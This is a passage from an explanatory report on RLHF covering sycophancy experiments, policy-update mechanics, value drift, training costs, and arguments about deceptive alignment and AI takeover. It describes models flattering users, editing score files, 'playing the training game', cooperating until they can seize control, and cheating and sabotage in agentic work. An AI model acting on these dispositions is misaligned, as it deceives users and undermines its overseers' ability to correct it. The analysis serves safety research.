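Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then measured the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants were told it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

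| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Neither a warmer tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI significantly changed participants' judgments of the dispute. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. Warning people that they are talking to a machine may therefore do little, since they don't recognize the answer as flattery.

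The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the live chats, some participants may have been right about their conflict, so endorsing them was not necessarily a mistake.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that making chatbots more sycophantic than usual did not polarize people's choices, which is a reason for caution about sycophancy's effects on behavior. This finding is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results. The baseline chatbots in the 2026 paper, built on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, were already more sycophantic than most models, so making them more so may have changed little. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophancy with outright disagreement, and measured beliefs and intentions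 rather than choices.

### Why the preference matters for training

The quality ratings are the most important result for RLHF because they resemble the judgments that developers train on. A reward model fitted to such ratings would score endorsement higher, and policy optimization could then amplify it under the conditions that Shapira and colleagues derived. Part of the harm falls on people outside the conversation who don't rate the responses, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

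Fact-checking wouldn't help much here, because an answer can endorse bad conduct without making a false claim. Longer-term feedback might help if users later regret following the advice. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but users who still believe they were right may also stay satisfied.

Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings, so the last step is an inference. Each participant also saw only one kind of answer, which makes the ratings closer to thumbs-up clicks than to comparison labels. Someone who reads an endorsement and a criticism side by side may notice what the endorsement leaves out and prefer the criticism. Participants who imagined someone else's dispute preferred endorsement at least as much as those who discussed their own in live chats, which suggests that a personal stake isn't necessary for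 the preference. The live chats differed from the imagined disputes in other ways, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a personal stake.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card, the technical report published with a model, describes Opus 4.7 as less prone to sycophancy than the company's earlier models and other leading models.

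Independent measurements are less encouraging. Every model tested in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gave more reasons for the user's position than against it, and on average agreed with participants and flattered them. Models released since 2024 showed a slight upward trend that could be due to chance (p = 0.136). Some users' positions are sound, so giving more supporting reasons is not always a fault, but a general decline in sycophancy should still have shown up in this measure. Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* on a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse.

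In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers with less flattery. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, average length fell by 12% and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. OpenAI's note on the update included no comparative results on flattery, so it is unclear how much the update reduced sycophancy. The additional errors may have come from shortening the answers rather than from reducing praise.

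Earlier that month, Arizona's attorney general had sued OpenAI, alleging that it concealed features that made ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people using it. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that on the same day OpenAI revised its Model Spec, dropping most of its detailed style rules and requiring the tone to adapt to each person's preferences. That could let users ask for blunter answers, but it also gives those who like flattery a way to get more.

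When sycophancy declines, better human feedback may not be the reason. In 2025, OpenAI planned to change how it collected and used feedback, but also to refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. Its emergency fix for GPT-4o was an edit to the system prompt, with no new training. Comparing a finished model with its predecessor, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.7, cannot separate these causes.

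## What policy optimization instills in the model

Two policies can earn the same score for different reasons, and only one may have the disposition the developer wanted. Which one RLHF favors depends on what each training update changes in the network.

### One update

The policy writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm compares each score with an expected score. PPO gets the expected score from a second network trained to predict scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm, uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt. The update makes answers that score above the expected score more likely and the others less likely.

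In the chicken question, suppose an accurate answer A scores 1.5 and a firm but wrong answer B scores 0.5. If the policy writes A 20% of the time, the expected score is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. A scores 0.8 above this, and B scores 0.2 below it. A step of size 1 raises the probability of A from 20% to about 26% for an illustrative policy with one adjustable number per answer and no KL penalty.

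A real language model has billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and each one affects many answers. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, write the expected push on parameter i as

g_i = E[ ( r(x, y) − r̄(x) ) · h_i(x, y) ]

Here r̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt, and h_i(x, y) is how fast the log-probability of answer y rises as the parameter increases. They also prove a limit on the size of the push:

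|g_i| ≤ √(average variance of the reward) · √F_i, where F_i = E[ h_i(x, y)² ]

F_i is the parameter's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's own answers are to that parameter. The limit fits the earlier finding that a reward model with nearly flat scores trains a policy slowly.

The formula has no term for why a parameter affects an answer. If accurate recall, a habit of adding qualifications and an attempt to please the reader all helped produce answer A, the update strengthens each according to how much it influenced A's probability.

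Suppose a model has one internal signal for accuracy and another, twice as strong, for what the reader would like to hear. In training, both always favor the same answer. Training starts both weights at zero and raises each in proportion to its signal's strength, say to 0.4 and 0.8. The favored answer then has log-odds of 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.0, so the model gives it 88% of the time. On a new prompt where the signals conflict, the accurate answer has log-odds of 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2, so the model gives it 23% of the time. If the accuracy signal had been twice as strong instead, the model would have received the same reward in training but given the accurate answer 77% of the time on the new prompt. Labels on prompts where the signals conflict could distinguish the two models, provided that raters recognized the accurate answer.

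### Changes inside the network

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to trace what preference training changes. It used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic, with training pairs generated by software instead of human raters. On prompts that tend to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, though the parameters barely changed. The parts of the network that promote toxic words were still there, but small changes spread over earlier layers made them activate less strongly. When Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the vectors that trigger those parts by ten, toxicity rose to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability without removing it.

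*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found this account incomplete. Setting only the toxic neurons in pre-DPO models to their post-DPO activity levels reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of DPO's effect came from elsewhere in the network. This changes the explanation of how DPO lowered toxicity, but not Lee and colleagues' finding that the reduction is easy to reverse.

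*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms, including PPO and DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of parameters stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The parameters that did change were spread across nearly every layer. Training only those parameters from the start produced almost the same model as training all of them. Two DPO runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed parameters, compared with 37% expected by chance.

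The KL penalty made little difference in a test with GRPO, where 69.8% of parameters stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Similarity between the training answers and the policy's own mattered much more. DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% of parameters unchanged.

Later measurements weaken the case that preference training adjusts only a small, separate part of the network. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that Mukherjee and colleagues should not have used a fixed threshold to decide whether a parameter had changed, because the precision of the usual 16-bit number format depends on the size of the number. With a corrected test, 36% to 92% of parameters stayed the same after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

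*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) traced much of the effect to rounding. In its experiments, training computed a change for about 99% of parameters at each step, but the 16-bit format rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a parameter's value. For a parameter of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, or about 26 times a typical change of 0.000003. The training software keeps a more precise copy in which small changes add up, but any single step leaves about 99% of the 16-bit values unchanged.

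Learning can be concentrated in a small fraction of a model's parameters, even if rounding inflates the count of unchanged ones. Zhang and colleagues selected the parameters with the highest Fisher information before training and froze the rest. Training 0.1% of the parameters of a small Qwen model gave 85% of the full improvement in mathematics, and training 5% gave 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse.

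The figures from Miahi and Belilovsky and from Zhang and colleagues may not carry over to RLHF, because both studies used automatically checked rewards. More importantly, the share of parameters that RLHF changes doesn't indicate how deeply it changes a model's disposition, because none of these counts identifies what the changed parameters do. In GPT-2, altering seven vectors was enough to undo the effect of training, while a change to most of a network might affect only its style.

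### How far preference training moves a model's values

Behavior gives more direct evidence. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen models took on topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change. They saved copies of each model throughout training and had GPT-4o classify each copy's answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning set most of these positions early. The probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model would give a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and neared its peak within the first 9% of fine-tuning. Later preference training on UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, had smaller effects, which the table gives in percentage points.

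| Topic and stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0 | +10 | −1 |
| Climate change, support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Climate change, oppose | −1 | +10 | −3 |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that works without a reference policy. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which is accurate for some cells but understates a shift of 20 or 27 points. The three methods also moved the models in different directions on the same data. They attribute the generally weak effect to the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets, which usually take similar positions, so the labels carry little information about values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference training did change the models' positions.

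WildChat, one of the supervised datasets, consists of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The neutral tone that new models learned from WildChat may therefore come from GPT-3.5's RLHF training.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the content of the labels exactly. They took survey questions that majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently, and varied the share of training examples that gave each group's answer. The effect of training carried over to survey questions outside the training data, though more weakly, so preference training did more than set the answers to individual questions.

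DPO preserved much of a model's existing partisan leaning. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on an even mix of answers from both sides brought every version of a Llama model close to neutral, however partisan it had been. DPO on the same mix left the versions near where they started, and a strongly partisan one returned to neutral only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other side.

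Models with the same political leaning also differed in how easily it could be overridden. Among versions that gave mostly Republican answers after two training stages, attempts to override them at run time changed 10% of answers in those with a neutral first stage and 2% in those that had leaned Republican from the first stage. After one kind of further training, the figures were 36% and 20%. The groups are broad, and the versions that were Republican throughout may have been more extreme to begin with. Still, the result fits the difficulty of judging a model from its answers, since the training history left differences that ordinary questions didn't reveal.

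### Dispositions that earn the same reward

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent does well in training by pursuing one goal, then competently pursues that goal in new situations where its developers wanted something else. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no good way to predict when this will happen, and it studies the problem with simple agents that choose between objects. A language model's good answers after RLHF could come from any of at least five dispositions.

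A model with the intended values gives honest, useful answers because it cares about honesty and about the people it helps. A model with a trained character has learned to write as a certain kind of assistant would. This is a natural result of RLHF, because the ideal policy reweights what the reference policy could already write, and a pretrained model can write in many voices. An approval-seeking model tries to make people think well of its answers, and a reward-seeking model tries to get a high score by any means. A model may also behave well in training to protect some other goal until it can act on that goal.

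In ordinary conversations, all five may write the same thing. The table shows how each would most likely behave in two situations that RLHF training might never include. In one, an agent notices a mistake in its finished work that no person will ever find. In the other, it discovers that it can edit the file that records its scores.

| Disposition | Mistake nobody will find | Access to the score file |
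|---|---|---|
| Intended values | Corrects it | Leaves the file alone and reports the access |
| Trained character | Corrects it, as long as the situation still calls up the assistant | The same, with the same condition |
| Approval-seeking | Leaves it, unless owning up would make a good impression | Leaves the file alone if people might find out |
| Reward-seeking | Leaves it, unless a correction would raise the score | Edits the file |
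| Ulterior ends | Does whatever serves its goal, and corrects it if this could be a test | Edits the file only if this serves its goal and seems safe |

A real model could be honest about facts, seek approval when discussing a user's poetry, and follow simple habits everywhere else. Many of the faults already described, such as padding and excessive formatting, don't require the model to have a goal.

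### Why some researchers expect the dangerous dispositions

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training may produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and that this goal may differ from the training objective. Such a model could still behave well in training to avoid being changed, which they called deceptive alignment. They set three conditions for it: the model's goal has to extend beyond the current update, the model has to know enough about training to see what would get it changed, and it has to expect that the threat of being changed will eventually pass.

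The update formula supports only part of this argument. A model that cooperates for ulterior ends gets the same scores as one that means well, so RLHF puts no pressure on the deceptive model to change, but it also gives the well-meaning model no push toward deception. Whether deception arises then depends on what the network can learn most easily and on what it learned before RLHF.

Of the three conditions, knowledge of training is the easiest to meet, because pretraining data include plenty of text about RLHF. The condition about long-range goals is harder to meet in a chatbot, because RLHF usually scores one answer at a time and so doesn't reward plans that span many conversations. Training an agent on long tasks does reward planning, but only within the task.

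Some proponents add that a vast number of long-term goals would lead a model to cooperate in training, while only a few goals are intended. But counting goals doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one. Training makes small changes to a particular pretrained network, which is not like drawing a goal at random.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) addresses human feedback more directly. She imagines a company that trains a very capable model on people's ratings of many kinds of computer work and takes only the obvious precautions. The raters make systematic mistakes, so an honest answer sometimes scores lower than one that exploits a mistake. A model that understands how people will score it and acts accordingly therefore scores higher than one that is always honest. Cotra calls this behavior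 "playing the training game".

While people remain in control, such a model has good reason to behave well. Once many copies are doing work that people cannot follow, they could get more reward by seizing control of the scoring than by doing the work. Penalizing early signs of trouble might only teach the model to wait for a better opportunity. Cotra argues that much the same danger arises if the model pursues something other than reward, because control would help it get that too.

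The experiments on hurried raters and on sycophancy support the premise about raters' mistakes. The inference from those mistakes to a general pursuit of reward is weaker, because a policy can collect most of the extra reward by learning particular exceptions, such as agreeing with users on certain subjects. For example, the policies that invented details about nonexistent studies had learned a habit that scored well under one reward model, and they needed no concept of reward to learn it.

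Learning separate habits becomes less efficient as training grows more varied. If developers keep changing the tasks, the raters and the reward model, a habit that once earned reward may start to lose it, whereas a model that works out what the current grader rewards can adapt at once. Cotra's argument therefore applies better to a future model trained on almost everything than to InstructGPT.

### Turner's reply

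Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the idea that reinforcement learning naturally produces agents that want reward. In his view, reward determines which computations the algorithm strengthens, and the agent need not care about reward or even represent it. In his example, a trainer presses a button to give reward whenever the agent puts trash in a bin. The agent is processing information about trash and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens that processing. Even if the agent later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training has never strengthened a plan to reach it.

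The update multiplies each parameter's influence on an answer by the answer's score, and the policy need not see that score. If a policy never tries to tamper with its scores, it is never rewarded for tampering, so the update cannot reinforce that behavior.

Unlike Turner's trash collector, a language model has already been trained on text about raters and reward models before RLHF begins. If predicting what a rater will like helps it write high-scoring answers, the update strengthens the computation behind that prediction, along with everything else that contributed. Williams and colleagues saw something close to this when their policy learned to recognize the few simulated users who rewarded manipulation and to treat them differently. Training had strengthened computations about the rater, but this doesn't show that the model valued a high score for its own sake.

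Turner argues against presuming that an agent will come to value reward, but he doesn't claim that it never could. He leaves open how often computations about the grader help produce high-scoring answers.

### Experiments on preference training itself

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit its graders. They first trained it further on synthetic documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also began exploiting other errors that the documents described but that training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

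Separate habits cannot easily explain the additional behaviors, because no reward had ever taught them to the model. The model had connected its knowledge of reward models with its own conduct. Cotra's argument depends on this connection, which Turner's does not assume. But the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the incentive, so the experiment shows that preference training can have this result, but not how often ordinary RLHF does. The model may also have learned to act as its documents led it to expect an assistant would, which would be closer to a trained character than to a desire for reward.

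The experiment also tested whether people could detect the model's objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three discovered it by examining the network's internals, behavior and training data.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used RLHF to try to correct a misaligned model. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do harmful things it hadn't been trained to do, including cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts then made the model behave well in tests that resembled chats, but it remained misaligned when working as an agent.

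The original misalignment came from rewards that a program assigned, so it doesn't count against RLHF. But RLHF's failure to fix it does count, at least against RLHF with such a narrow range of prompts. If the training had instilled good values, the model should have behaved well in agentic work too. Instead, the training seems to have taught it how to behave in chats. A developer who tested the model only in chats would have concluded that it was safe.

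A more varied set of RLHF prompts worked much better. That counts in the method's favor, because a developer who knows where a model misbehaves can include such situations in training. But we can't tell from behavioral tests alone whether success on the wider tests meant that the model's disposition had changed or that it had learned to behave well in more situations. As with Claude 2, some of the labels may not have come from people.

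### Why the conduct of 2026 agents is weak evidence

Current AI agents, like chat assistants, go through several kinds of training, so their behavior doesn't prove that RLHF does or doesn't work, though people often cite it as proof. Miahi and Belilovsky describe GRPO as the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models, often on checkable tasks. An agent that cheats on a coding task may have learned to cheat during this kind of training. Good conduct may also come from a stage other than RLHF, or from monitoring that blocks bad actions.

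Models can also inherit traits from other models, which makes it harder to tell whether RLHF caused an agent's conduct, just as it complicates the search for the source of sycophancy. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's output picked up value preferences from it, even when the output contained no explicit questions of opinion. To attribute an agent's conduct to RLHF, researchers would need to take two versions of the agent that differ only in that stage and test both on agentic tasks.

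### The objection to scoring inner and outer alignment separately

Turner also thinks that the division into inner and outer alignment is a mistake, because he sees reward as a tool for shaping a model, which doesn't need to describe the finished product. Parents, for example, can raise an honest child with praise that is sometimes mistaken. On this view, judging RLHF by what a perfect maximizer of approval would do tests a policy that nobody is going to train. Finding a reward that stays safe under unlimited optimization and getting a model to care about exactly that reward are both extremely hard problems, and Turner sees no need to solve either one to get a model with good values.

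A reward that fails outer alignment can still produce a good model. If honest answers earn the highest score on most prompts, RLHF could strengthen the model's honesty in general, and the model might then stay honest even on prompts where flattery would score higher.

The outer test remains useful because it doesn't assume that the policy has reward as its goal. The formula for π* describes where optimization pushes the policy, whatever goes on inside the model, and the experiments on sycophancy and overoptimization support this. The two tests also call for different fixes. A developer who finds that raters reward confident falsehoods should change the labels, while one who finds that the model behaves well only in chats should change the range of prompts.

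Turner's objection does expose a flaw in the strict definition of inner alignment, under which a model is inner-aligned if it pursues the training objective. If that objective is human approval, a model that pursued approval everywhere would pass, and an honest one might fail. For RLHF, the sensible standard is whether the model acquires the disposition its developers intended and keeps it in situations that training didn't cover. The tests for outer and inner alignment then no longer divide the problem cleanly in two, but each can still find faults that the other misses.

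### What RLHF adds toward inner alignment

RLHF is useful mainly because it can separate dispositions that lead to different answers. On a prompt where honesty and flattery conflict, each reliable label lowers the reward for flattery, and the policy update then makes flattery less likely. This works well against faults that raters can see, provided that developers find the prompts that expose them.

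It works less well against the pursuit of approval, because raters' labels record approval. It may not work at all against a model that cooperates to further a hidden goal, since such a model would give the right answer whenever it suspected someone was checking. This is why Hubinger's case for narrow reward modeling relied on inspecting the networks.

The result of RLHF also depends heavily on the model it starts from. RLHF can make a decent character formed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning more consistent and more likely to appear, but it may hide a bad one behind polite behavior in the situations that raters judge. A developer could check for this by leaving one class of tasks out of RLHF, then comparing the model's conduct on those tasks before and after training.

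## What RLHF costs to run

A developer that uses RLHF pays for raters, reward model training, generating and scoring answers during policy optimization, and engineers to keep all of this working. It also has to wait for labels. Hubinger worried that reinforcement learning in complex environments could be much less competitive than plain language modeling, because it needs fresh data from the current policy and learns little from each example. He added that the comparison wouldn't matter if nothing powerful could be built without reinforcement learning.

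### The figures that made RLHF look cheap

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs, so the total was between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking overlap, so they carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues reported the compute for the largest model in petaflop/s-days, one of which is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

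| Training | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Policy optimization | 60 | 1.6% |

OpenAI also saved money by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy and by having only one contractor label most comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that collecting several labels per comparison would have helped show where raters disagreed. They concluded that, for their customers' prompts, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

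*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons in weekly batches, so that the reward model could keep up with the policy's changing answers. The reward model's accuracy was still improving when collection ended. Assuming, for illustration, that each comparison took five minutes and labor cost $20 an hour, the labels would have taken about 118,000 hours and cost $2.4 million. Optimizing the 70-billion-parameter policy with PPO took only 18 to 37 hours, at 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each.

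### Where the compute goes now

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of one open model's costs. The Allen Institute for AI spent about 56 days on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 1,024 H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Pretraining and related stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine, or 16% of the total.

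Post-training's share looks much smaller in tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's post-training, or 0.8% of the 5.93 trillion in the main pretraining stage. Token counts understate the compute needed for post-training because developers run each stage several times to find good settings and use a lot of compute to test the results. The share in GPU-hours falls between the two measures, since many post-training jobs used only part of the cluster.

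Generating answers takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 machines generated answers while eight updated the policy, and those eight spent 75% of their time waiting. For the 7-billion-parameter model, generation took about 14 times as much compute as the updates. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so RLHF on short chat answers should take less compute.

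Software improvements cut one training run from about 15 days to six. Meta had also needed an engineering fix for Llama 2, because the technique that spread the model over many machines for training made generation about 20 times slower.

After Olmo 3's release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs. That added about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly 11% of what pretraining and its related stages had used. The rewards in these runs came from programs and a judge model, not from human raters, so this figure doesn't measure how much compute RLHF uses. But a developer that already trains on checkable tasks has most of the infrastructure that RLHF needs. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), for example, describes NVIDIA adding RLHF as a separate stage after two stages of such training.

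### How much of the preference data still comes from people

NVIDIA's recent models need far fewer human comparisons than Llama 2 did, partly because the company reuses them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, including 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from HelpSteer3. NVIDIA generated additional pairs by prompting a stronger model to write a bad answer and a weaker one to write a good answer. The reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained on HelpSteer3, a selection of Chatbot Arena votes and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) then used the same mixture for another model, without needing new labels.

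Some of the cost has moved from labels to compute. Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2 built their reward models from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. These reward models write out their reasoning about two answers before scoring them. Nemotron-Cascade 2 compared every pair of answers that the policy wrote to a prompt. With 16 answers, the number Nemotron 3 Nano used, this takes 120 comparisons per prompt.

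*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a method that uses less compute, in which the reward model compares each of the policy's answers with one fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4, so 16 answers need only 16 comparisons. NVIDIA also penalized the reward model for long reasoning. The fixed answer may become less useful as the policy improves, because a policy that wins nearly every comparison gets nearly the same reward for all its answers. NVIDIA still collected new preference data for this model.

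Ettinger and colleagues used no raters for the preference training of Olmo 3's reasoning models. They made 200,000 pairs by taking the winning answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the losing one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, without checking which was better. Preference training on such pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9, whereas training it only to imitate the winning answers lowered the average to 64.5.

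*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this shortcut by comparing labels based on model size with GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs. The two sets produced similar results, except on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers. The size-based labels cost almost nothing, but they record which model is larger, not what anyone preferred. Preference training has therefore become cheaper partly by replacing human feedback, so its lower cost doesn't show that RLHF itself has become cheaper.

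### Training directly on the labels

DPO removes both the separate reward model and the generation of answers during training. It uses (1/η) · log(π/π_ref) as an answer's reward, where π is the policy in training, and fits the policy to the labels through the Bradley–Terry formula. If a rater preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ( (1/η) · [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

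The expression in square brackets measures how much training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. Suppose again that the reference policy gives the accurate answer about refrozen chicken 20% of the time and the wrong one 80% of the time, and the rater chose the accurate one. The policy starts out equal to the reference policy, so the expression is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the accurate answer to 40%, the expression rises to 0.98, and at η = 1 the loss falls to 0.32. At η = 10 the same change lowers the loss only to 0.65, so moving the policy much further would still reduce it substantially.

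For each label, training only requires calculating the probabilities of two existing answers under two models. PPO, as Ouyang and colleagues used it, also needs a reward model, a network that predicts scores, and a policy that generates new answers throughout training. *GAW-PO* (2026) puts one run of preference training on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at about 40 GPU-hours for 209,000 pairs. For the 32-billion-parameter model, testing a full range of learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. A single run therefore used at most about 1,152 GPU-hours, or $2,300 at the price above.

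DPO gives up some advantages of a separate reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that developers can test a reward model on its own and use it to train the policy on unlabeled examples. InstructGPT's policy learned this way, but DPO can learn only from answers that a person or a machine has compared.

DPO may also make labels go out of date sooner. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, with new human comparisons in each. Meta trained its reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. A developer that saves compute with DPO may therefore have to spend more on fresh labels.

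### Getting more from each label

A small reward model costs little to train. In *ResponseRank*, a full run on MultiPref's comparisons took about an hour and a half on one H100 GPU, which would cost about $3. Most of the money goes to human annotators, so developers have a reason to choose carefully which comparisons to send them.

This approach is called active learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one label gives about the gap between two scores is

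p · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the first answer wins. A label carries 0.25 units of information when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so an even contest is worth five times as much as a lopsided one. In the ideal case, a developer could learn as much from 20,000 close comparisons as from 100,000 lopsided ones.

Real savings are likely to be smaller. A reward model may predict an even split because it has not learned enough or because raters disagree. Another label helps in the first case but adds little in the second. Raters also tend to take longer and make more mistakes on close comparisons. In their 2017 experiments with games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues selected the comparisons on which several reward models disagreed most. On some tasks this gave worse results than choosing at random.

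### What happens when raters need expertise or more time

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives recent prices for simple labels. The researchers paid people £9 an hour to identify hate speech in TikTok comments, which came to 8.3 cents per label including fees. GPT-5.2 labelled them for about a tenth of a cent each. Each human label took less than 20 seconds of paid time, but comparing two long answers takes minutes.

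For a comparison dataset, the bill is roughly

cost = comparisons × raters per comparison × hours per judgment × hourly rate

The table applies this to 100,000 comparisons. The hourly rates and the workforce of 1,000 raters, each working 30 hours a week, are illustrative. The 50-minute judgments match the time OpenAI's contractors typically spent reviewing code in the CriticGPT study.

| Raters | Time per judgment | Raters per comparison | Cost | Weeks needed |
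|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists, $20 an hour | 5 minutes | 1 | $170,000 | 0.3 |
| Experts, $100 an hour | 5 minutes | 1 | $830,000 | 0.3 |
| Experts, $100 an hour | 50 minutes | 1 | $8.3 million | 2.8 |
| Experts, $100 an hour | 50 minutes | 3 | $25 million | 8.3 |
| Experts, $100 an hour | 8 hours | 3 | $240 million | 80 |

Using experts, without giving them more time, multiplies the cost of labels by five, which a leading developer could easily afford. Time per judgment matters more. If three experts each spent 50 minutes on every judgment, the labels would cost nine times as much as the entire 56-day Olmo 3 run, which is more than a small laboratory could afford. A developer with a training budget of, say, $500 million would spend 5% of it on these labels.

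Delay is the more serious threat to a lead. Eight weeks of labeling would use up most of a three-month lead, and collecting fresh labels for several rounds would take longer. Labeling can overlap with other work, but later rounds can't start until the policy whose answers raters will judge has been trained. Hiring more raters would shorten the delay only if each field has enough experts.

A developer can also collect fewer labels of higher quality. By the √log M formula, cutting the number of labels from 100,000 to 10,000 would lose only about 11% of the attainable gain. Having three experts spend 50 minutes each on every comparison would then cost $2.5 million and take less than a week. If each judgment took a full day, the labels would cost $24 million and take eight weeks. The 11% figure is an extrapolation and may be too optimistic for a general assistant, because the 10,000 comparisons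 would have to cover every subject on which the reward model needs expert guidance.

RLHF in its usual form easily passes the test of training competitiveness because it uses modest compute compared with pretraining, developers can reuse its labels, and competitors run similar stages. It still passes with expert raters, and with judgments that take about an hour if developers reserve them for a limited set of difficult prompts. It fails if raters need a day for each of 100,000 judgments, which could happen as models take on longer projects. AI assistance might shorten that time, provided raters using it still find the errors that matter.

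Competition also affects how carefully a developer collects its labels. A rival that settles for five-minute judgments, or for labels written by a model, saves money and weeks of waiting. The cheapest version of RLHF is therefore the easiest to adopt without losing a lead, but its raters are also the most likely to approve answers they have not properly checked.

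## What RLHF gains and loses in task performance

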